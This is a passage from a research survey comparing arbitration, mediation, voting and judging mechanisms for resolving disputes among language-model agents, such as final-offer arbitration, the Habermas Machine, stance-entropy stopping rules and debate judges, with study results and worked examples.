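Binding arbitration can discourage people from conceding before the decision. Suppose one tenant wants 10 Mbps, another wants 90, and both expect an arbitrator to split the difference. If neither concedes, the award is 50. If the first tenant moves to 30, the award rises to 60. Every concession moves the award against the party that makes it, so both have a reason to hold out. Researchers who study labour disputes call this the chilling effect.

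A mediator that averages demands creates a milder version of the same problem. If one of two tenants overstates its demand by 10 Mbps, the average rises by 5 Mbps. The other tenant can refuse the result, but a figure from an algorithm may look more neutral than it is.

In 1966, the economist Carl Stevens proposed a remedy now known as final-offer arbitration. Each side submits a final figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it. The idea is that an extreme demand will probably lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate. Major League Baseball uses this method for salary disputes.

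For example, suppose the tenants think the arbitrator's idea of a fair rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70 Mbps, and that it will choose the closer offer. The high-rate tenant offers 70. If the other tenant offers 10, the arbitrator will always choose 70. An offer of 50 has an even chance of winning, which gives an expected rate of 60. An offer of 55 would win 62.5% of the time, but the expected rate would be 60.6, slightly worse for a tenant that wants a low rate. The tenants therefore move from 10 and 90 to 50 and 70, which still leaves them 20 Mbps apart.

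The remaining gap depends on how well the parties can predict the arbitrator. If they knew its estimate of the fair rate lay between 58 and 62 Mbps, the same reasoning would leave them only 4 Mbps apart. Parties facing a language-model arbitrator might be able to run the same model beforehand to see what it would choose. That could bring their offers closer together, or lead them to spend their effort on wording that the model favors.

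Evidence from people is less favourable to final-offer arbitration than the theory is. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1992) found that pairs failed to settle at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. Pairs settled much more often when there was no arbitrator and both got nothing if they failed to agree. This fits the chilling effect, though it may just show that people try harder to agree when they have more to lose.

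No one seems to have directly tested either the chilling effect or final-offer arbitration with language-model agents. The 5G tenants would suit such a test well. They could negotiate with the same demands under a mediator, an arbitrator that splits the difference, and an arbitrator that must choose a final offer. Researchers could then compare how far each tenant had moved just before the decision. The chilling effect might be weak in models that make modest offers by default. But the newer models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time when nothing rewarded cooperation, so they might well hold out once they worked out that conceding would leave them worse off.

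## The Habermas Machine and other designs that limit the mediator with a fixed rule

Final-offer arbitration restricts an arbitrator to one of two offers. A designer can restrict a mediator similarly by letting a language model draft the compromises and having a fixed rule choose among them. The best-tested example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground on political questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

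### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine in a project with 5,734 UK adults. They usually put people in groups of five and asked questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

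1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same rule picks one.
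6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine drafts and selects revised statements using the critiques. The participants rank them, then choose between the best revision and the original.

The Schulze method compares the options in pairs, and an option that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no option does. For example, A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The method then compares the strength of these chains of victories. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is useful because a model may draft the same compromise several times in different words.

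The Habermas Machine is a mediator in the strict sense, since the participants can criticise a statement or rank it last. But they were agreeing on a text rather than dividing something up. A participant could endorse a balanced paragraph about the voting age without giving anything up, whereas Agent A in the festival had to move its performance.

### The comparison with human mediators

For the main comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one random member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The test had no critique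 stage, so it shows a modest advantage over amateur mediators in writing a first statement.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part, rated the statements. They rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The closest support for this is that the raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

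In three tests, participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked the later version simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people, in which some revisions used the critiques and others ignored them. Participants gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the critiques. In Leventhal's terms, this is good evidence of representation, because what people wrote changed the result.

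The groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of participants on one side of an issue from the share on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points and an even split scores 0. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and the score did not change.

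This is a better baseline than most studies of mediators have, though those groups couldn't argue with one another as people normally would. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Writing privately and then reacting to a shared text may therefore matter more than who writes that text.

### What the election adds

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election, which combines predicted rankings with a voting rule, was the main reason people endorsed the machine's statements. The researchers found this by removing parts of the system one at a time. The machine's advantage thus came more from choosing well among many drafts than from writing one good draft.

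The festival mediator could have worked this way, drafting several timetables, predicting how A, B and C would rank each one, and applying a published rule to pick one. Anyone could then have checked why the mediator chose 1:00 PM over 12:30.

The predictions need to be accurate, though. The researchers trained a small model on people's actual rankings, and it did better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did with only a prompt. Both models are old now, and a current one may need less training. A wrong prediction works like a miscounted vote, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings.

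The election can also choose only from the drafts it receives. The researchers made sure the model didn't submit the same draft twice, but they didn't require the drafts to cover a range of views. If all 16 drafts lean towards the majority, no voting rule can select a compromise that the minority would have liked better.

Other designs also use a model to add options for people to choose from. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes "generative social choice", in which people propose norms for how chatbots should adapt to their users. A model then writes new statements that may win more support than any of the original proposals.

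### Two voting rules, two winners

Suppose the sales, design and support teams must choose a time for a weekly meeting. Support works late shifts, so 9:00 is bad for it. The table shows how each team ranks three compromises, with ratings out of 10 in brackets.

| Team | 9:00 | 11:00 | 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1st (8) | 2nd (6) | 3rd (1) |
| Design | 1st (8) | 2nd (6) | 3rd (1) |
| Support | 3rd (1) | 1st (7) | 2nd (4) |

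Under the Schulze method, 9:00 wins because it beats both 11:00 and 4:00 by two votes to one. A rule that compares the times by their lowest ranking from any team picks 11:00, the only time that no team ranks last. The majority here shows only that the support team is outnumbered, whereas in a debate with a correct answer it can be evidence of who is right. If sales and design always want the same time, the Schulze method could give support its last choice every week.

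Protecting the worst-off party also has a drawback. In a company with 100 teams, the second rule could let one team's objection to 9:00 override the first choice of the other 99.

An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used ratings instead of rankings. Its researchers tried rules ranging from "utilitarian", which gives everyone's ratings equal weight, to "Rawlsian", which counts only the most dissatisfied person's rating. In the example, 11:00 wins under both rules because it has the highest total (19, against 17 for 9:00 and 6 for 4:00) and the highest minimum (6, against 1 for each of the others).

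However, ratings are easy to exaggerate. If sales claimed that 11:00 was worth only 3, the total for 11:00 would fall to 16 and 9:00 would win. The false rating leaves sales's ranking unchanged, so it would have no effect under the Schulze method.

Parties can also manipulate rankings. Under the rule that avoids last places, sales could falsely rank 11:00 last, so that every option is somebody's last choice. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their machine assumes people state their views sincerely, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. This is a bigger concern in a negotiation than in a discussion of public policy, because each party has something to gain.

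### How the machine treated minorities

Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer can give a minority more influence by changing the voting rule. The machine they tested gave every participant's ranking equal weight. To see how much influence minorities had in practice, they used a program that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement.

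Minorities made up 29% of the participants on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the first statement appealed to the majority and the minority then criticized it. The critique stage therefore seems to have protected minorities without any change to the voting rule.

The participants' own views shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can therefore give a minority extra weight while the discussion makes that minority smaller. This may be fair, since people may have heard good arguments. The weight of 0.36 describes the wording of a text, so it would be a poor measure of fairness in a dispute over money or time.

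### Mediation compared with a voting rule

*Natural-Language Mediation versus Numerical Aggregation in Multi-Stakeholder AI Governance*, a 2026 study by Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues, compares the two approaches directly. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) summarise the study as finding that mediation by a language model can favour marginalised groups, while aggregation tends to produce the highest overall utility. Their summary gives no figures and does not define a marginalised group. The study's data are synthetic five-point ratings, which the researchers generated from descriptions of people with a stake in education.

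Forster and colleagues add that the study tested only one aggregation rule, which is a serious limitation. A rule that adds up ratings will favour total utility, while one based on the lowest rating will favour whoever is worst off, so the result may reflect the chosen rule more than voting in general. A fairer comparison would apply a language-model mediator and several rules to the same preferences, then check how the smallest group fares under each.

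Forster and colleagues propose combining a voting rule with a language model. The rule makes the decision, so anyone can trace each party's influence, and the model explains whose concerns the decision favoured and what the others gave up. They have not yet tested this. A fluent explanation could make an unfair rule easier to accept, so the parties should be able to see the votes as well.

### Who chooses the rule

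A mediator without a fixed rule still has to weigh the parties' preferences somehow. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, looked at what happens when nobody tells the model how to do it. In one of the cases, two users rate five options from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
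| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but the first user would hate it. Option D has the highest minimum rating. When the users let the model choose the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus picked C, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 picked D. The choice of model can therefore change which user gets the better deal, even when the ratings and instructions are identical.

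Du tested the three models on 1,200 such conflicts, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. When the prompt didn't say who should choose the method, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time, usually without first asking the users how to weigh their preferences. When the users kept that choice, the models almost never picked an option. They showed which method led to which result and asked the users to decide. When the users handed over the choice, all three models always made a recommendation.

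The table below shows the percentage of recommendations that went to the option with the highest total. Nearly all the others went to the option with the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, nothing said | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, nothing said | Film ratings, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
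| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so lack of skill doesn't explain the differences. The models also weren't following a stable policy of their own. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the chosen option changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. A losing party could fairly complain that another run might have gone its way.

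The study involved two users, explicit ratings and no bargaining. In a real negotiation, preferences are harder to infer, so the model probably has even more discretion. If a prompt asks only for "a fair compromise", the mediator must choose between helping the group as a whole and protecting whoever would lose most. The parties could choose a rule before they see any proposals, when they don't yet know which rule will favour them. If they can't agree, the mediator can at least show what each rule would produce, as Du's models did when the users kept control.

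### Fixed scores for conflicting records

Agents can also disagree about facts. If several agents share a memory, one may record that the meeting room has a projector and another that it doesn't. Many systems simply keep the latest entry. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose an arbitrator that contains no language model. Their Conflict Resolution Tracer gives each claim a score:

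score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

- Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default.
- Evidence depends on the source. A database record gets 0.90, a document 0.75 and an agent's unsupported claim 0.30, each multiplied by how relevant it is.
- Trust is the share of the agent's past claims in the same field that proved correct. A new agent starts at 0.5.

The system ignores agents' stated confidence because agents could inflate it. If the two claims' scores differ by at least 0.05, the system keeps the higher-scoring claim and archives the other. If the difference is smaller, the existing claim stays in use and the system keeps the new one as an unresolved alternative.

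Suppose a day-old database record lists a projector in the room, and an agent now claims without evidence that there isn't one. Both sources have neutral trust, and both claims are fully relevant. The record scores (0.5 + 0.90 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.633 and the new claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.600. The gap is 0.033, so the system keeps both.

If the record were three days old, its recency would be 0.125 and its score 0.508. The unsupported claim would then win, even though a projector is unlikely to disappear in three days. A fixed formula makes decisions predictable, but they can still be wrong. The designer can lengthen the 24-hour setting or change the weights, and Jlassi and colleagues do not claim that equal weights are best.

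They compared the new system with one that always keeps the latest claim, using online rumours, questions answered from web sources and an artificial memory test. The figures below are percentages, with the latest-claim system first and the new system second. A wrong overwrite means the correct value was available but the system chose another.

| Test | Cases decided | Correct when decided | Wrong overwrites, share of decisions |
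|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 100.0 → 73.7 | 16.0 → 17.7 | Not measurable |
| Web questions | 89.5 → 20.6 | 38.4 → 42.2 | 12.2 → 3.9 |
| Artificial memory | 96.6 → 57.7 | 58.8 → 69.2 | 23.3 → 12.7 |

Wrong overwrites fell significantly in both tests that could measure them, but accuracy on decided cases rose significantly only in the artificial test. The system also left many more cases open, including nearly four-fifths of the web questions. If open cases count as errors, the older method did better on all three tests. Keeping both claims makes sense when a wrong record would do more harm than a delay, as in a medical file.

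The promised identical results also depend on the order in which claims arrive. When the researchers replayed claims one at a time, the system always ended in the same state. When agents submitted them simultaneously, it matched that state in 30% of runs on one workload and never on two others. No claims were lost, but the one treated as current could differ between runs. Negotiating agents often write at the same time, as the festival parties did, so a designer would need to fix the order of claims first.

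Like MiniRep, this method suits conflicts over what is true and could not settle the festival dispute. Keeping both claims would leave the parties deadlocked, although a mediator could usefully record both demands while the parties look for a compromise.

### An arbiter that acts only on conflict

In *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a central "arbiter" agent that stays inactive until another agent asks it to resolve a conflict. The arbiter then applies a stored policy, such as a priority order for agents that want the same resource, and sends back a decision, which makes it an arbitrator in the strict sense. When it can't resolve a conflict, it passes the conflict to a person.

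AWS warns that sending every interaction through the arbiter would create a bottleneck, and that having no arbiter leads to deadlocks. Both warnings are plausible, but the page is engineering advice and reports no experiment.

An arbiter that waited for negotiating agents to ask for help would avoid the needless interruptions that hurt some groups in *ProMediate*. It would also miss problems that neither party notices. A and B had no open conflict once they settled on 1:00 PM, so neither would have called the arbiter about the unused slot at 12:30.

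AWS suggests storing the policies separately so that the operator can correct a bad one quickly. This is sensible within one company's system, but if the agents represent different companies, whoever controls the stored policy could change the priorities during a dispute unless every party had to approve the change.

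## Judges in debates that have a correct answer

When agents disagree about a fact or a calculation, researchers can check a judge's decision against the correct answer. They usually study such disagreements through multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's arguments and answer again. A judge may then pick or write the final answer. The debaters have no interests of their own, so the main concerns are accuracy and cost.

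### Two debaters and a judge

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They had found that a model reflecting on its own answer rarely changed it, even when the answer was wrong. They therefore had one model argue for an answer, a second disagree, and a third judge. The judge ends the debate after any round in which it decides the debaters have produced the correct solution. If they reach the round limit first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

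One of their questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4. The circle turns three times because the larger circumference is three times the smaller one, and once more because it travels around the other circle. The extra turn is easy to miss. GPT-3.5 answered 3 when it reasoned step by step and gave the same answer after reflecting. In the debate, one side pointed out the extra turn and the judge accepted it.

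On 200 trick questions like this, GPT-3.5 scored 26% alone, 27.5% with reflection and 37% with the debate. GPT-4 scored 51% without debate, so a better model helped more than a judge did.

Liang and colleagues found that the choice of debaters mattered more than the choice of judge. In a translation test, human raters gave GPT-3.5 debaters 3.69 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 judged them and 3.47 when a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, did. Vicuna debaters scored 3.20 with Vicuna as judge and 3.25 with GPT-3.5. The study also found that a judge tends to favor the debater that runs on the same model. That would be a serious problem in a negotiation where each party brings its own model.

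### Verdict, vote and consensus

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists majority voting and consensus as the main alternatives to a judge. If two of three agents answer A and the third answers C, a majority vote returns A immediately, while a consensus rule makes the agents keep talking until they all agree. A judge reads the arguments and may choose C.

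Voting works best when the voters make independent mistakes. Agents that share a model or training data often make the same mistake, and then a majority is weak evidence that an answer is correct. A judge can overrule a wrong majority, but it can also overrule a correct one, and any bias it has will affect every debate it judges. Tillmann mentions one such bias, in which the order of the answers influences the judge. The review also describes an earlier experiment in which a judge did better than a majority vote on questions where the debaters had failed to agree, which suggests using a judge only in those cases.

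### Stance entropy

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, test a judge of that kind against four other ways to end a debate:

- Early majority stops after any round in which more than half the agents agree.
- Unanimous consensus stops when all of them agree.
- Verbal confidence runs all five rounds, then picks the answer whose supporters rated their own confidence highest on average.
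- Stance entropy stops when the answers are concentrated enough.

Stance entropy measures how widely the agents' answers are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i. H is 0 if everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, H_max, if the answers are spread evenly over all the options. The debate stops when H falls below a threshold that rises with the number of agents, n:

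θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

The researchers chose the value 0.14 because it gave the best average accuracy on a separate set of 100 questions.

With three agents and four options, H_max is log₂ 4 = 2 and the threshold is 2 × (1 − e^(−0.42)) = 0.69. If two agents answer A and one answers C, H = −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.92. This is above the threshold, so the agents keep debating and would stop only if all three agreed.

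The rule becomes less strict as the number of agents or options grows. The table applies the formula to seven agents.

| Votes | Entropy | Stops with 2 options (θ = 0.62)? | Stops with 4 options (θ = 1.25)? | Stops with 10 options (θ = 2.08)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4–3 | 0.99 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4–2–1 | 1.38 | Not possible | No | Yes |
| 3–2–2 | 1.56 | Not possible | No | Yes |

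Stance entropy can be stricter or looser than a majority vote. With four options, a 4–3 vote ends the debate but a 4–2–1 vote doesn't, although the leading answer has four of the seven votes in both cases and a bigger lead in the second. With ten options, an answer can win with three votes out of seven. Stance entropy needs only a program that counts the answers, not a central agent.

### When the judge is called

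In the judge protocol, a debate ends without a judge if all the agents agree after round 1. Otherwise the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, such as factual grounding, logical structure and handling of counterarguments. It averages the totals for each answer, and the answer with the highest average leads. The agents then revise their arguments, and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads in both rounds, it wins. If the leader changes or the scores tie, a majority vote decides.

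Suppose two agents answer A and score 22 and 26 out of 40, while a third answers C and scores 31. C leads by 31 to 24 because each answer gets the average score of its supporters, however many there are. If C leads again in round 2, it wins against the majority. If A leads in round 2, the vote decides, and A wins as long as its two supporters stay with it. A minority answer therefore wins only if the judge prefers it in both rounds. This protects against a mistake in one round but not against a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident, detailed writing.

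### Accuracy and cost

Bilgin and colleagues used 100 questions from each of four tests and ran every setting five times. MMLU tests general knowledge with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and CUAD has yes-or-no questions about contracts.

The table gives percentage accuracy and the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) generated per question, with five agents. The mixed group combined three small models (Phi-4, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5). Its single-agent row is for Qwen-2.5, the strongest of the three.

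| Method | Phi-4, MMLU | Tokens | Mixed group, MMLU | Tokens | Mixed group, CUAD | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.0 | 269 | 71.6 | 287 | 72.8 | 302 |
| Early majority | 60.0 | 2,568 | 76.0 | 1,170 | 68.6 | 1,134 |
| Unanimous consensus | 61.6 | 3,573 | 76.6 | 1,882 | 70.2 | 1,951 |
| Stance entropy | 59.4 | 2,258 | 76.2 | 1,093 | 69.8 | 1,446 |
| Verbal confidence | 59.2 | 6,311 | 72.8 | 5,936 | 71.6 | 6,149 |
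| Judge | 68.4 | 2,509 | 77.0 | 2,547 | 69.8 | 2,618 |

The judge, GPT-5 mini, helped Phi-4 a lot on MMLU, but it is a much stronger model. On its own, it scored 90.8% on the same test and generated 550 tokens per question. Having it answer the questions directly would have been far more accurate than having it judge the weaker models' debate. The judge made little difference when the debaters were also copies of GPT-5 mini. Five copies scored 91.0% on MMLU with a judge and 91.4% with unanimous consensus. On MMLU-Pro, debate with a judge scored 84.0%, compared with 82.8% for a single agent.

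Stance entropy did best with seven agents and ten options. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.4 to 1.8 points more accurate than early majority for the three small models and the mixed group, with 21% to 34% fewer generated tokens. The accuracy gains are within the normal variation between runs, but the reduction in tokens looks real. It probably comes from the looser threshold, which lets a debate end before any answer has a majority.

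None of the protocols helped much on contract questions. Qwen-2.5 alone beat every mixed group, and GPT-5 mini scored 83.4% alone but at most 81.8% in any debate.

The token counts also understate the computation the judge uses, because they cover only what the models write and the judge has to read the arguments too. Tillmann reports an analysis in which the amount the judge has to read grows with the square of the number of agents when every agent talks to every other and the judge receives the whole history.

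### Seven protocols without a judge

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of voting with three levels of consensus. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing an expert, discussed the questions without a central agent. The table gives the average score for each family of protocols, with a single agent reasoning step by step for comparison. Scores for SQuAD 2.0 are based on overlapping words, and the others are based on accuracy.

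| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks and voting suits reasoning tasks. They suggest that consensus makes several agents check each fact, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. But voting's average lead of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from the murder mysteries and the reading test, and voting and consensus were level on StrategyQA.

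The protocols also changed how long the agents talked. Voting could not start until the third round, and voting groups took 3.38 rounds on average, against 1.42 for consensus groups. The extra discussion may therefore explain some of the difference in results. However, when the researchers varied the number of rounds before a vote on StrategyQA, longer discussions slightly reduced accuracy overall.

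Approval voting, in which an agent can vote for any number of answers, failed to produce a decision 59% of the time because the agents often approved every answer. Scores rose by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before reading the others, probably because the agents had less chance to copy one another.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

A judge that reads several complete solutions may miss the one step where they part ways. AgentAuditor, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, sends a central model directly to that step:

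1. The system splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so the solutions form a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge.
3. At each branch, an auditor model reads the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each side.
4. The auditor picks the better-supported branch and continues until it reaches an answer. It can also keep a second branch alive in case an early choice was wrong.

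In one word problem about pizza, a majority vote had chosen a wrong answer. The auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities for different pizza sizes and another for adding a person called Kate who wasn't in the question.

The auditor is a judge in the sense used here, since it picks the final answer. It averaged about 3.2 points more than majority voting across four debate systems and four tests. The ordinary judge did no better than voting on average in three of the systems and was barely ahead in the fourth. The biggest difference was on questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right:

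| Method | School maths, majority right (%) | School maths, only a minority right (%) | Competition maths, majority right (%) | Competition maths, only a minority right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary judge | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

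The auditor also used fewer tokens per question, 973 including those it read, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the number of supporters a branch had did not indicate whether it was right, partly to stop the auditor from siding with the majority. Some of its lead may therefore come from the training rather than the tree.

The method can't help if every agent makes the same mistake, and it has little to correct if the agents are already good. On school maths, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points for a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for the stronger Qwen-7B, which already scored over 92% with voting. Current models would probably have even less room to improve on these tests.

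### Picking an answer or deliberating

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) tested whether deliberation beats picking the best of several answers. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the alternatives, GPT-4o mini ranked the drafts, a central agent scored them against a rubric, or five agents each defended a draft in a formal debate before GPT-4o chose the winner.

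| Method | Win rate (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks directly | 82.5 | 6,400 |
| Ranking | 3.2 | 6,323 |
| Rubric | 0.6 | 8,346 |
| Debate, then GPT-4o picks | 13.8 | 15,884 |

Every method had a central agent, so the results don't show how well a method without one would work. They suggest that a capable judge should read the drafts itself, without a debate beforehand. But GPT-4o also decided which method won, so it was partly grading its own choices. A second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with it 68.4% of the time. The four win rates add up to about 100%, so 82.5% and 13.8% seem to be shares of all wins rather than results of a head-to-head comparison. The win rates also don't show how many answers were correct. Ranking and the baseline both returned one of the five drafts, so Ranking's answers were probably not as much worse as the win rates imply.

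A much more elaborate system did not do well overall either. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) gave four agents different roles and 14 types of move, such as "challenge" and "bridge". The agents propose options separately, criticise and revise them, then score the finalists. If no option has a clear lead, enough support or freedom from serious objections, a series of fixed rules decides. No outside judge takes part, and one of the four agents, the Integrator, chooses only if the other rules fail.

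Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks, including policy analysis and software design. Many had no single correct answer, so a separate model rated the quality of each result from 1 to 10. "Hidden-profile" tasks require combining information that no single perspective contains.

| System | Who picks the answer | Tokens | Overall quality | Hidden-profile tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
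| Single agent | The agent | 3,809 | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 |
| "Simple voting" | A judge, from four separate answers | 31,987 | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 |
| Unstructured debate | No separate judge described | 9,458 | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 |
| Structured deliberation | The four agents' scores or fixed rules | 237,565 | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 |

The structured system used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and produced worse results overall. It beat the single agent only on the five hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points. Despite its name, "simple voting" used a judge, and it scored higher overall than the structured system with about an eighth of the tokens.

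The structured system recorded dissent in a minority report in 98% of cases, and none of the other systems wrote one. Such a report could be valuable in a negotiation, where a losing party may want its objection on file. But it didn't mean that the agents had examined the problem more thoroughly. The single agent listed more risks (10.5 against the structured system's 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8).

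### Losing facts on the way to agreement

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether consensus among agents means that they have pooled what they know. They tracked individual facts through discussions of news stories and moral dilemmas. They broke each case into short facts and marked the ones that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial "yes" or "no" position. The agents then talked for three rounds without a judge or any other central agent.

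When GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news and could all read one another's messages, the share of critical facts that appeared in at least one agent's answer fell from 100% to 66% after one round, 44% after two and 32% after three. Agents that went through three rounds without interacting lost 19% of those facts, so most of the loss came from the discussion. Across models and ways of connecting the agents, groups lost between 22% and just over 72% of them.

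Meanwhile, the agents' positions converged, which Wan and colleagues measured with stance entropy. Bilgin and colleagues use the same measure to decide when to end a debate. Low entropy shows that the agents agree, but they may agree because they have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them. In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority also matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to stop them from dropping facts.

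A fact counts as "lost" when the agents stop mentioning it, but even a good summary omits some facts. To test whether the losses mattered, the researchers gave the groups moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. Some of those errors may come from the agents starting with partial information and assigned positions, rather than from the discussion.

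A judge that reads only the last round can't weigh facts that dropped out of the debate earlier. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of evidence but have not tested it. A summariser could keep this record if it added new facts each round instead of rewriting the whole summary.

### When one agent has all the information

If discussion loses information, one alternative is to give everything to one agent and let it decide. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tried this with 180 planning tasks. In some, two agents with different information about the ingredients and the guests' tastes planned a menu. In others, three agents divided up work, and one of them, the leader, made the final decision. All the agents shared a goal. In the "centralised" version, a single agent received all the information and decided in one round. This agent was not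 a mediator or a judge, because it had no other agents to hear from.

The centralised agent did better in all 28 menu comparisons, which covered seven models, two kinds of menu task, and versions with and without mathematical tools. In task allocation, it did worse in 7 of 14 comparisons. The table shows some of the task-allocation results without tools, as a percentage of the best possible score. A plan that broke a rule, for example by using more resources than were available, scored zero.

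| Model | Deliberation, split information | One agent, all information | Deliberation, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The difference between deliberation with split information and the centralised agent is too small to mean much for GLM-4.7. It is larger for GPT-4.1 mini, and grows to 23 points when the agents have tools (68.0 against 44.8). After reading some of the cases, Wang and colleagues concluded that talking gave the agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes. The last column supports this conclusion, because agents that had all the information and could also discuss it did best with every model shown.

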